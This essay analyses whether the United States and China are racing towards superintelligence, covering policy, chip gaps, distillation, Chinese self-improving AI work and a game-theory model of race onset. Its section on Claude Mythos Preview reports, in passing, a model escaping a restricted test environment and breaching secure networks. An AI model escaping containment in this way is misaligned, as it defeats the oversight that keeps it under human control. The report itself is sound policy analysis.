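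An earlier case shows how easily officials can cite a rival's progress to justify a decision they had already made. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose ability surprised many Americans. Sacks said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump "was right to rescind" the order. But Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal it, so R1 can't have been the cause.

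The reasoning that connects China to deregulation is common enough to have a name. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight could remove. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. Moving faster produces a lead that lasts.
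2. Regulation slows developers down by a significant amount.
3. The country is safer overall if it gets the technology sooner and with fewer safeguards.

Abiri rejects all three. On the first, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that dropped safety rules to move faster would keep its lead only briefly. An advocate of racing could answer that a brief lead is enough if an intelligence explosion happens during it. But that would persuade only officials who expect one, and the administration has mostly defended deregulation by citing jobs, investment and market share.

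Trump's view of AI's dangers is weak evidence of whether he wants to race. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He might believe that because he thinks AI is too weak to threaten humanity, which would give him no reason to rush towards superintelligence. Or he might think it will be immensely powerful but easy to control, which would give him a strong reason to rush and less reason than most people to be careful. By early November, according to Reuters, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, so he at least treats China's position as a limit on how far American safety measures can go.

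### Did companies create the race story?

Transformer's account draws on a forthcoming paper whose co-authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI. They argue that American technology firms spread the story of an AI race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

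Several of their examples involve a company asking for something specific:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese companies.
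- In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, because it would let China take the lead.
- In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for the Action Plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

These examples show that companies found the story useful. It is harder to show that the story changed what the government did, since Trump's officials might have favoured deregulation anyway. Transformer points to personal connections. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. But both men may simply believe what their former colleagues believe.

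The companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic and Nvidia both say that the United States must stay ahead of China, but Anthropic says this requires restricting chip sales, while Nvidia says it requires allowing them. Because belief in a race can support either policy, knowing that an official holds this belief does little to predict which policy that official will choose.

The story of a race may serve the AI companies' interests, but they didn't invent the rivalry. China's government published a plan in 2017 to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and by Transformer's own account that plan first alarmed Americans. The companies added the idea that Beijing was rushing towards AGI in particular, beginning with Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is strongest on this narrower point. He calls the idea of a race to a decisive strategic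 advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could become self-fulfilling.

Transformer acknowledges that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AGI and China. People on both sides of the argument have therefore taken money from the same source, though this doesn't make the article wrong.

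Amodei's argument for staying ahead doesn't depend on whether China is racing now, because the state could later take over powerful AI that Chinese companies had built without a national programme. He warns that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a group of democracies should develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. They would then share the economic benefits with authoritarian countries that moved towards democracy, while those that refused would face a stronger army.

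But under his plan, a group of countries would build quickly while cutting off its rivals. That would be racing by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, and the threat of a superior army would give Beijing a strong reason to race too. (Amodei himself called for a slowdown in September 2026.) American rhetoric may already have had a milder effect of this kind. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for a conference when the Action Plan appeared, and heard a Chinese participant say that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

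### A verdict on each sign

| Sign of a racing government | Verdict, December 2026 | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It states a goal of reaching superintelligence first | Not met | The stated goal is dominance in AI generally, and officials have described winning as market share |
| It directs public money or compute to that goal | Not met in public | Companies pay for the most advanced AI, and the Genesis Mission is for science |
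| It takes control of the leading laboratories or makes their work secret | Partly met | It can stop a release, as it did in June, but it doesn't direct research or keep it secret |
| It decides to move faster because of the rival's progress | Partly met | Trump has cited China's position as a reason for lighter oversight, but he also let Nvidia sell H200s to China |

On this evidence, the United States has not started a one-sided race to superintelligence. The third verdict could change fastest. Congress would normally have to fund a national programme, but the Commerce Department needed only its existing export powers to take Anthropic's best models off the market. It did so ten days after Trump signed an order under which cooperation was voluntary.

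## Is China trying to build superintelligence, and could it keep pace?

By December 2026, no public evidence showed the Chinese government committing national resources to reaching superintelligence first. Beijing has supported AGI research for years, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. In November, the Communist Party's theoretical journal warned that AI could threaten human survival in an intelligence explosion. But most Chinese AI policy is about getting factories, hospitals and offices to use AI.

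Beijing would also enter a race behind the US. The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months in mid-2026, and Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones. Beijing could decide not to race because of that gap, or could start early to make up for it.

### AGI in Chinese policy

The 2030 date that American intelligence agencies keep citing comes from a plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017 to make the country the world's leading AI power by then. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), point out in *China's Advanced AI Research* that the plan also aims for a "first mover advantage". They think the phrase implies that the leader's advantage will keep growing, because AI will help to build better AI. If they are right,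 Chinese planners were already thinking about something like an intelligence explosion five years before ChatGPT.

The phrase "first-mover advantage" is weak evidence that a government is pursuing self-improving AI, because it might want the same advantage in batteries or electric cars. The researchers themselves made the link to self-improving AI to explain why moving first would matter.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, makes a broader case. Matthew Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, traces the goal through several years of policy:

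- **October 2018.** President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, that AI was a strategic lever in global competition, and urged scientists to explore its frontiers.
- **2020.** The city government of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.
- **2023.** The city announced that it would pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui hosted AGI competitions.
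- **April 2025.** A few months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI.
- **August 2025.** The State Council issued its AI Plus policy, which aims to spread AI through the economy and has milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson argues that Beijing can pursue both AGI and widespread use of AI. Widespread use brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China technology that other countries can't cut off. If this is right, China's enthusiasm for putting AI into factories is not evidence that it lacks interest in AGI.

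But Johnson has to infer the most important claim, that China is aiming for AGI. Xi didn't use the term AGI in 2018, though Johnson argues that the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". Johnson also treats the 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI. The AI Plus policy covers AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI, all of which a government might want even if it weren't pursuing AGI.

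Translation makes the problem worse, because the Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI. Hannas and colleagues examined its use in hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level.

The Politburo used the term "general-purpose AI" in spring 2023. A couple of months later, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, the Party newspaper *People's Daily* explained that the term meant systems that could do several kinds of task, as opposed to specialised AI. Party media often clarify big announcements this way, so the explanation probably reflects what the leadership meant.

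The newest plan, the 15th Five-Year Plan, is harder to explain in the same way. It was published in March 2026 and guides Chinese policy until 2030. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, it is the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI became popular and the United States began restricting advanced chips. In it, the government encourages researchers to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence deals with general-purpose large models separately. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the two terms can no longer mean the same thing.

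Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". (AGI-pilled means believing that AGI is coming within years and will change everything.) The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI, and exploring pathways to AGI falls far short of a crash programme to build it. The plan is good evidence that Beijing now considers AGI worth researching, but it sets no deadline for AGI and no goal of beating the United States to it.

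### The case that China wants something else

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly by trying to get more out of each chip, giving their models away so that people will build on them, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Most of them talk less about AGI as a turning point in history than American developers do.

Government policy also emphasizes applying AI. AI Plus supports its use in science, manufacturing, education and health care, and the new five-year plan makes robots and other AI-controlled machines a target industry. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the most influential Chinese view may be that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. No country came to dominate the twentieth century by being the first to reach some final level of electricity, so officials who think of AI this way have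 little reason to see it as a race to an endpoint.

Xi's April 2025 speech can also support this view. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) emphasises a different part, where Xi lists China's strengths as its data, complete industrial system, many uses for AI and vast market. A vast market would be of little use to a secret laboratory. Xi then calls for companies to lead a system that brings AI and industry together.

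In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China was racing to AGI, and judged that the sceptic had the stronger case. The sceptic relied mostly on how little the government was spending:

- A national AI "megaproject" had cost only $300 million, split among dozens of small research projects.
- The industry ministry had included AGI in a funding round along with the metaverse, and the projects involved data centres with just 1,024 chips.
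- The Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years covered everything from chips to drones and new materials.
- Baidu showed a chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to let the public use it.

Some of the sceptic's other evidence is out of date. The sceptic said nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips and investors were unwilling to bet on AGI. By September 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) was running a model on a cluster of more than 100,000 chips and had raised billions of dollars to make AI that improves itself. But the money came from stock market investors, so it doesn't show that the government has changed its mind.

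China's treatment of American chips is better evidence. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. A government that expected a race to end within three years would want as many good chips as it could buy, because domestic factories would take too long to catch up. Beijing acted as if it expected the race to last much longer, and Washington's decision to sell the chips suggests that it did too.

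### The same facts, read in different ways

In an August 2026 study, CNAS sets out four interpretations of whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. It doesn't choose between them, and concludes that the truth may be "a messy and still-developing mix" of all four. Comparing even two of them shows that most of the evidence does little to establish which is right.

| Evidence | If Beijing wants AGI | If Beijing wants useful AI |
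|---|---|---|
| The 2017 plan's "first mover advantage" | The leader's AI will build better AI, so the lead will grow | The first country to build an industry usually earns the most from it |
| Xi's April 2025 speech | A tacit endorsement of AGI (Johnson) | A call to combine AI with industry (AEI) |
| AI Plus | Widespread use pays for frontier research and keeps it popular | Widespread use is the goal |
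| State support for robots | AI has to learn from the physical world to become general | China's workforce is shrinking |
| Limits on H200 imports | China needs its own chips for a long contest | There is no hurry, so domestic industry comes first |

The readings also overlap in practice because Chinese researchers choose their words to suit the government. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that justify AGI research by citing AI Plus, and academics who write about what AGI could do for manufacturing. An official might approve such a project to improve factories while the scientists running it hope to build AGI, without either side lying about its reasons.

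Those scientists sometimes speak directly to China's top leaders. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can perceive and act in the physical world, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at the session where Xi spoke. Qian also finds phrases in the new five-year plan that closely match what leading Chinese AI scientists had been saying for a year or two. If Beijing adopts AGI as a national goal, the idea may come from its scientists, and outsiders could first see it in their speeches.

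### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Several Chinese companies are much more explicit than their government about pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, saying the most powerful AI was still far from AGI.

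Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has gone furthest. In early 2025 he called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal, arguing that wages make up about half of the world's GDP, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. By September 2025, Johnson reports, he was calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

Wu may be unusual. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the Chinese debate, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AI to match people but don't plan around AI that far surpasses them. This is one observer's impression, though it fits most of the companies' statements. What the companies expect also affects how likely they are to push Beijing into a race. A company that expects superintelligence might tell the government, as Aschenbrenner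 told Washington, that whoever builds it first will dominate the world, while one that expects human-level AI will ask for chips and contracts.

Since September 2026, Chinese companies have also spoken openly about AI that improves itself. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

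Zhipu has published the most detail. In September it had to move a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, onto Chinese-made chips. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026) that the company went from a first test to serving all of the model's users in two weeks, on more than 100,000 chips. By the end, the system handled 3.2 times as much work as at the start. An AI agent built on the related model GLM-5.3 helped find bottlenecks, suggest fixes and write some of the code.

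*唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the agent did it. An agent that learns only that the system has slowed by 20% doesn't know where to look, so the engineers built quick, lightweight tests that showed it whether a calculation was right, where the time was going, and which option worked best under which conditions. In one case the agent traced a delay to code that never released a lock, and the fix cut the overhead of moving data from over 30% to under 1%.

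Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" of it now existed. People still set the goals and reviewed every risky change. The agent made a model cheaper to run, which is different from making it smarter. Large gains are also easier when software is immature, as Zhipu's was on these chips. Zhipu's result is therefore much weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress.

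Zhipu wants its models to do more of the work of building their successors. 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes a stock-exchange filing in which the company said it was raising about HK$39 billion ($5 billion). About 60% will go towards its next model, towards a system it calls "fully self-training", and towards computing infrastructure for both. In that system, each model would help to produce its successor's training data, build the practice tasks that the successor learns from, and improve the software that both run on. People would still check samples of the data.

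### A different route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists think AI can't become general by writing code alone. In the approach Qian describes, a model first learns to predict how the physical world responds to actions. It then controls a robot and repeatedly updates itself based on the results of its actions. Even Zhipu, which treats coding agents as central, has started to invest in this approach. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that state-funded institutes are exploring it too.

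China is short of chips and very good at making robots, so this theory, in which AGI depends on robots, suits it better than one in which AGI depends on chips. Qian suspects that the theory grew partly out of the chip shortage. American laboratories have plenty of chips, and many of their researchers believe that AI will become superintelligent through software.

The difference could delay a race. Robots take longer to learn from the world than programs take to run experiments on themselves, so officials who accept the Chinese theory will expect AGI later and see less need to hurry. Qian thinks even if Beijing decided to race, it wouldn't rush to build the kind of superintelligence that American laboratories have in mind. The two governments might then commit huge sums to different technologies, each unsure whether the other was in the same race.

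But some Chinese laboratories are moving towards automated AI research, as American ones are, without describing it in the same terms. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in September 2025 that its AI had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, said in February 2026 that AI generated 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Better coding tools are useful to any software company, so a laboratory can get a long way towards automating AI research without believing in AGI.

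### The warning in *Qiushi*

*Qiushi* is the Communist Party's theory journal, and officials read it for signs of what the leadership thinks. Around 16 November 2026, it warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

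The article may be less significant than it seems. It doesn't call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the term for "intelligence explosion", in the looser sense of a burst of intelligence. Others may see the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Other senior figures had been saying similar things for months. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in July Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain "under human control". In September the minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers had been warning about. State media had covered superintelligence itself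 as early as February. In an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued that safety should come first.

So Chinese officials probably aren't dismissing superintelligence as science fiction, the reaction Rendall and colleagues expect from policymakers. That removes one obstacle to a race, but it also gives Beijing a reason to hold back. The Communist Party puts its own survival first, so it has more cause than most governments to fear a machine it can't control.

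For now Beijing seems to want to manage the risk of AI while continuing to develop it. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported both positions on the same day in September. In a more ambitious article that *Qiushi* published in May, Yu Xiaohui, head of a state research academy, cited Xi's instruction that speeding up AI development was a strategic question for the country.

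### How late would outsiders notice a change?

ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that outsiders should watch for the government or major investors pulling resources together while changing their tone in public. In China this could take several forms:

- The government moves most new AI chips to one or two laboratories, and other companies complain of shortages or cancel projects.
- Leading companies stop releasing their best models, and their researchers stop publishing.
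- Regulators approve new models much faster, or exempt a favoured laboratory from approval.
- Beijing drops its limits on foreign chips and buys whatever it can.
- Officials give AGI a date, a budget and a leader.

There is already some evidence of the second. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. But the regulators might want limits because the models have become good at hacking. They have not yet decided, and Chinese laboratories are still giving away models near their best.

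Qian warns against relying on what officials and companies say. Western analysts search Chinese speeches for the terms "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement", which Chinese researchers often have no reason to use. Chips and people are harder to disguise, but outsiders would have to watch them closely. CSET has warned that the United States and its allies still lack the means to gather information about Chinese AI research in enough detail to make good decisions.

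Distillation gives a rough idea of the delay. In September 2026 three American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the advisory dates the activity from late 2024, nearly two years earlier. The agencies may have known long before they said so, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported cases of their own. But the evidence was passing through American companies' own servers, and a programme inside a Chinese data centre would be harder to detect.

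But a full national effort would be harder to hide than a distillation campaign because it would be larger. Chinese companies would notice within weeks if they lost access to new chips, and the news would probably get out within months. A quieter start, in which one laboratory received secret funding and priority for chips, could stay hidden for a year or more.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

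The AI Futures Project's seven-month figure is an average, and China is closer in some areas than in others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report that Americans can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas of national security, especially hacking.

The committees' main example is a Zhipu model. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months isn't much shorter than seven, but anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees say that removing its safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

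Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, shows how fast Chinese models are improving and how differently a company can behave from a government in a race. The Next Web reported that month that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A month later, the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A government racing for an advantage in cyberwarfare would be very unlikely to tell its best laboratory to weaken a model's hacking ability and then publish the weights.

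A gap measured in months can also understate the leader's advantage when the leader is speeding up. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind, and American companies then double their pace for a year while Chinese companies keep theirs. The Americans would make as much progress as they would have made in 24 months at the old pace, and the Chinese would make 12 months' worth. The gap would grow from seven months' worth of progress to 19. But the Chinese models would match what the Americans had nine and a half months earlier, so the lag in calendar time would grow by only two and a half months.

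If Chinese companies doubled their pace too, the gap would stay at seven months' worth of progress at the old pace, but the lag would shrink to three and a half months. So it matters a great deal whether Zhipu's small loop turns into something like the acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders who looked only at the lag in calendar time could think that China was keeping up when it was falling far behind.

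### Chips and electricity

China's main weakness is compute. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. Alibaba's plan from early 2025, then the largest by any private Chinese company, was for about $52 billion over three years. Zhipu will spend about $3 billion on its next model and its infrastructure. The four American companies would spend that much in less than two days, though their spending also covers much besides training.

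American export controls cause much of this gap, because they keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and Chinese factories can't yet make replacements. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's output is only 4% of Nvidia's. China's share of the world's AI computing power is probably higher, closer to the AI Futures Project's rough estimate of 12%, because Chinese companies also have older Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

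Zhipu's cluster shows that Chinese chips are good enough for some purposes. The company says that processing a given amount of text on the cluster now costs close to what it does on mainstream Nvidia chips. But the cluster runs a finished model for users, and engineers can split that work among many loosely connected machines. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange data constantly, and Tang complained that these chips were short of memory and of bandwidth between chips.

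The controls have also made Chinese engineers use their chips more carefully. Chan told Congress about designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text, and about a DeepSeek method that reduces the computing needed to process long documents. Zhipu has since adopted DeepSeek's method. Chinese companies publish so much that they already share some of their best ideas without an order from Beijing. But Americans can read the same papers, so these methods help China do more with its chips without necessarily closing the gap.

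If China could get enough chips, it would probably have less trouble than the United States finding the power to run them. It generates more than twice as much electricity, and its government has designated eight regional hubs for data centres, including one in Inner Mongolia. Chinese chips tend to use more power for the same work, but China's larger supply makes that easier to manage.

China could also concentrate its existing chips in one laboratory. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed to estimates that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, scattered across small and often underused data centres. If the leading laboratory had a tenth of the country's AI chips and the government raised its share to half, it would have five times as much compute without China making any more chips. Mixing different kinds of chips would waste some of this compute, and the other companies would suffer.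 Even so, companies' progress today may understate what a crash programme could do.

### Smuggling, distillation and open models

Chinese companies can also get around the controls. *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026) summarises a November report by the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which alleges that China obtains advanced chips through legal purchases and sophisticated smuggling networks. The committee says Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", from chips to applications. The committee is a strong critic of China, but even it describes a goal of independence and military strength, which Beijing could pursue without trying to build superintelligence.

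Smuggled chips add to China's total, but they are hard to gather in one place. A smuggler can deliver a few thousand chips through a shell company much more easily than the hundred thousand matching ones that a large training run might need.

Distillation does more to close the gap in models. Chinese laboratories train their models on huge numbers of answers from American ones, often collected through fake accounts, which is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce such answers. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee think that much of China's apparent progress depends on distillation. Brookings says it is probably only part of the explanation, since Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations that leading American researchers recognise. The committees want tougher policies, so they had reason to stress the copying. Still, the two views are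 compatible, because distillation could explain much of how Chinese models behave while Chinese engineering accounts for their efficiency.

Distillation works only on models that American companies let people use. If a company kept its best model for its own research, Chinese laboratories couldn't distill it, and the gap would probably widen. The same would happen if the US government made the laboratories secret. China would then have to do the research itself, steal the weights, or accept falling behind.

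Open-weight releases attract users and developers around the world, but a company that gives its model away earns less from it. The committees say that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. They say Beijing is paying to gain global influence and make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

These releases also let outsiders see how far China has got. When Moonshot or Zhipu publishes a model, American testers can measure its capabilities within days. If the releases stopped, the US government would have to guess at China's progress and might easily overestimate it.

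### How the gap affects the start of a race

A government that is far behind may decide that a race isn't worth entering. As long as China can stay seven months behind by copying, publishing and buying, it gets most of the benefits of AI at a fraction of America's cost, and can let American companies make the expensive mistakes. This strategy makes sense if Dan Wang is right that Chinese laboratories would build their own superintelligence soon after an American one.

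Waiting makes much less sense to someone who expects an intelligence explosion. If the leader's advantage keeps growing, a seven-month gap could become one that China can never close. A Chinese leader who believed this would have a reason to start a crash programme early, while the gap was still small. *AI 2027* has China racing for roughly this reason. The *Qiushi* article shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party's press, but it treats the explosion as a danger to humanity and doesn't urge China to get there first.

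Theft would be quicker than a crash programme, but it might also make such a programme more attractive by giving the government something worth concentrating its chips on.

The size of the gap therefore matters less than whether Chinese leaders think it is about to grow. OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's warning to investors have given them some reason to think so. The two House chairmen gave them another in their foreword to the November report, which said that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'". People in Washington now use that term for any AI, but an analyst in Beijing might not realise this.

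## What could make a race start suddenly?

As far as public evidence shows, neither government was racing to superintelligence in December 2026. But either could commit to a race within weeks, even though new data centres take years to build. The US Commerce Department used existing powers to take Anthropic's best models off the market, and Beijing could multiply one laboratory's computing power by moving chips to it.

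A race could begin within months if something persuaded both governments to pursue superintelligence, or persuaded one and alarmed the other. The trigger might be a public demonstration of AI's power, a false report about the other side, secrecy at the leading laboratories, or a crisis that at first had little to do with AI.

### What happened after Claude Mythos Preview

A demonstration could lead to a race like this:

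1. An AI system does something of obvious military value.
2. The rival government learns about it and finds that it can't get the system.
3. Its leaders conclude that the next system will leave them further behind, and start a national effort to catch up.
4. The leading government sees that effort and starts one of its own.

The first two steps happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into software. According to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the model found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that had gone unnoticed for 16 years. It also escaped from a restricted test environment. Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained the model to do some of these things; the abilities came with general improvements. A rival might reasonably infer that every better model would also be better at hacking.

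The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* warned that abilities like this model's could be used to sabotage banks, government networks and energy supplies. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access to selected organisations, eventually more than 40, so that they could repair their software first. The project left out Chinese companies.

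The American government reacted in contradictory ways. It had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models, but The Wire China reported that it now seemed keen to work with the company to protect government systems. Newsweek's *Why the AI Nightmare Is a Dream Come True* (2026) reported in June that Mythos had, in certain contexts, penetrated some of the most secure networks of the National Security Agency, America's electronic spy agency. That month the government cut off foreign access to the model. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that by August the government had banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and Trump was worrying publicly that tighter controls might make America "come in second to China". Most of these measures were about who could use Mythos, and none was a programme to build a stronger model.

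In China, industry reacted faster than the government. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC complained that Glasswing's members could fix flaws in software that Chinese banks and hospitals also used, while Chinese companies had to find the same flaws themselves. In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". Shen (2026) reported in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou wanted a Chinese equivalent to deter the United States, as nuclear powers deter one another. Zhou's company sells cybersecurity, so it would probably gain from such a project.

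Chinese security firms and elite state universities were already developing AI agents and training specialists for cyberattack as well as defence, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that one Chinese firm claimed its AI could find flaws on nearly the scale that Anthropic reported for Mythos.

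Chinese officials were anxious but did much less in public. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in August that they saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and resented being denied it even for ordinary use. They were drafting sanctions and other penalties in case Washington moved first, but The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* reported that they had no immediate plans to act. They also wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi Jinping's planned September visit to the United States.

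The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his list of AI risks that month and named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The next day, China's internet regulator issued guidance that listed loss of control as a core risk of AI.

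Mythos frightened people in both capitals, but eight months later there was still no visible race. This is good evidence that a demonstration, at least of hacking, isn't enough by itself to start one. A country can answer a hacking model with another hacking model, which is what Zhou asked for, without trying to build superintelligence. Mythos's lead was also short, according to one American developer, who thought Zhipu's open model had roughly caught up by September.

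The shock may also have been larger than the advance justified. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. We don't know how either government would react to a system that its rival couldn't match for years, or to one that could find and disable nuclear submarines.

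### How a mistaken belief could start a race

Rendall and colleagues think AI is especially likely to create a security dilemma, because nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles. Tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. They also think China might feel compelled to race if it believed the United States was racing.

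A race might start just because one government stops trusting the other to hold back. In the last version of their scores, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank mutual restraint above racing alone, because governments that cooperate on safety gain something a lone racer doesn't. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together. A hunter who doesn't trust the others goes after a hare instead.

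Take these scores for one government, which keep the same order:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the probability this government gives to its rival racing. Its average score is 4(1 − p) if it holds back and 3(1 − p) + p if it races, so racing is better once p is above 50%.

The threshold depends on the cost of two mistakes. A government that races needlessly, against a rival that would have held back, gets 3 instead of 4. A government that holds back while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. The general rule is:

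threshold = cost of racing needlessly ÷ (cost of racing needlessly + cost of being left behind)

Each mistake costs 1 point here, so the threshold is 1 ÷ 2.

Suppose officials come to believe that winning alone would be almost as good as mutual restraint, and raise the score for winning alone from 3 to 3.8. If the rival holds back, racing then scores only 0.2 less than restraint, so the threshold falls to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. The government still prefers mutual restraint, but it will race if it sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will.

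A small rise in a government's estimate of p could start a race suddenly. The government carries on as before if its estimate rises from 10% to 16%, but begins a crash programme if the estimate reaches 18%. Its rival sees the programme, becomes almost certain that it is in a race, and joins in. Each government ends up with 1 point instead of a possible 4.

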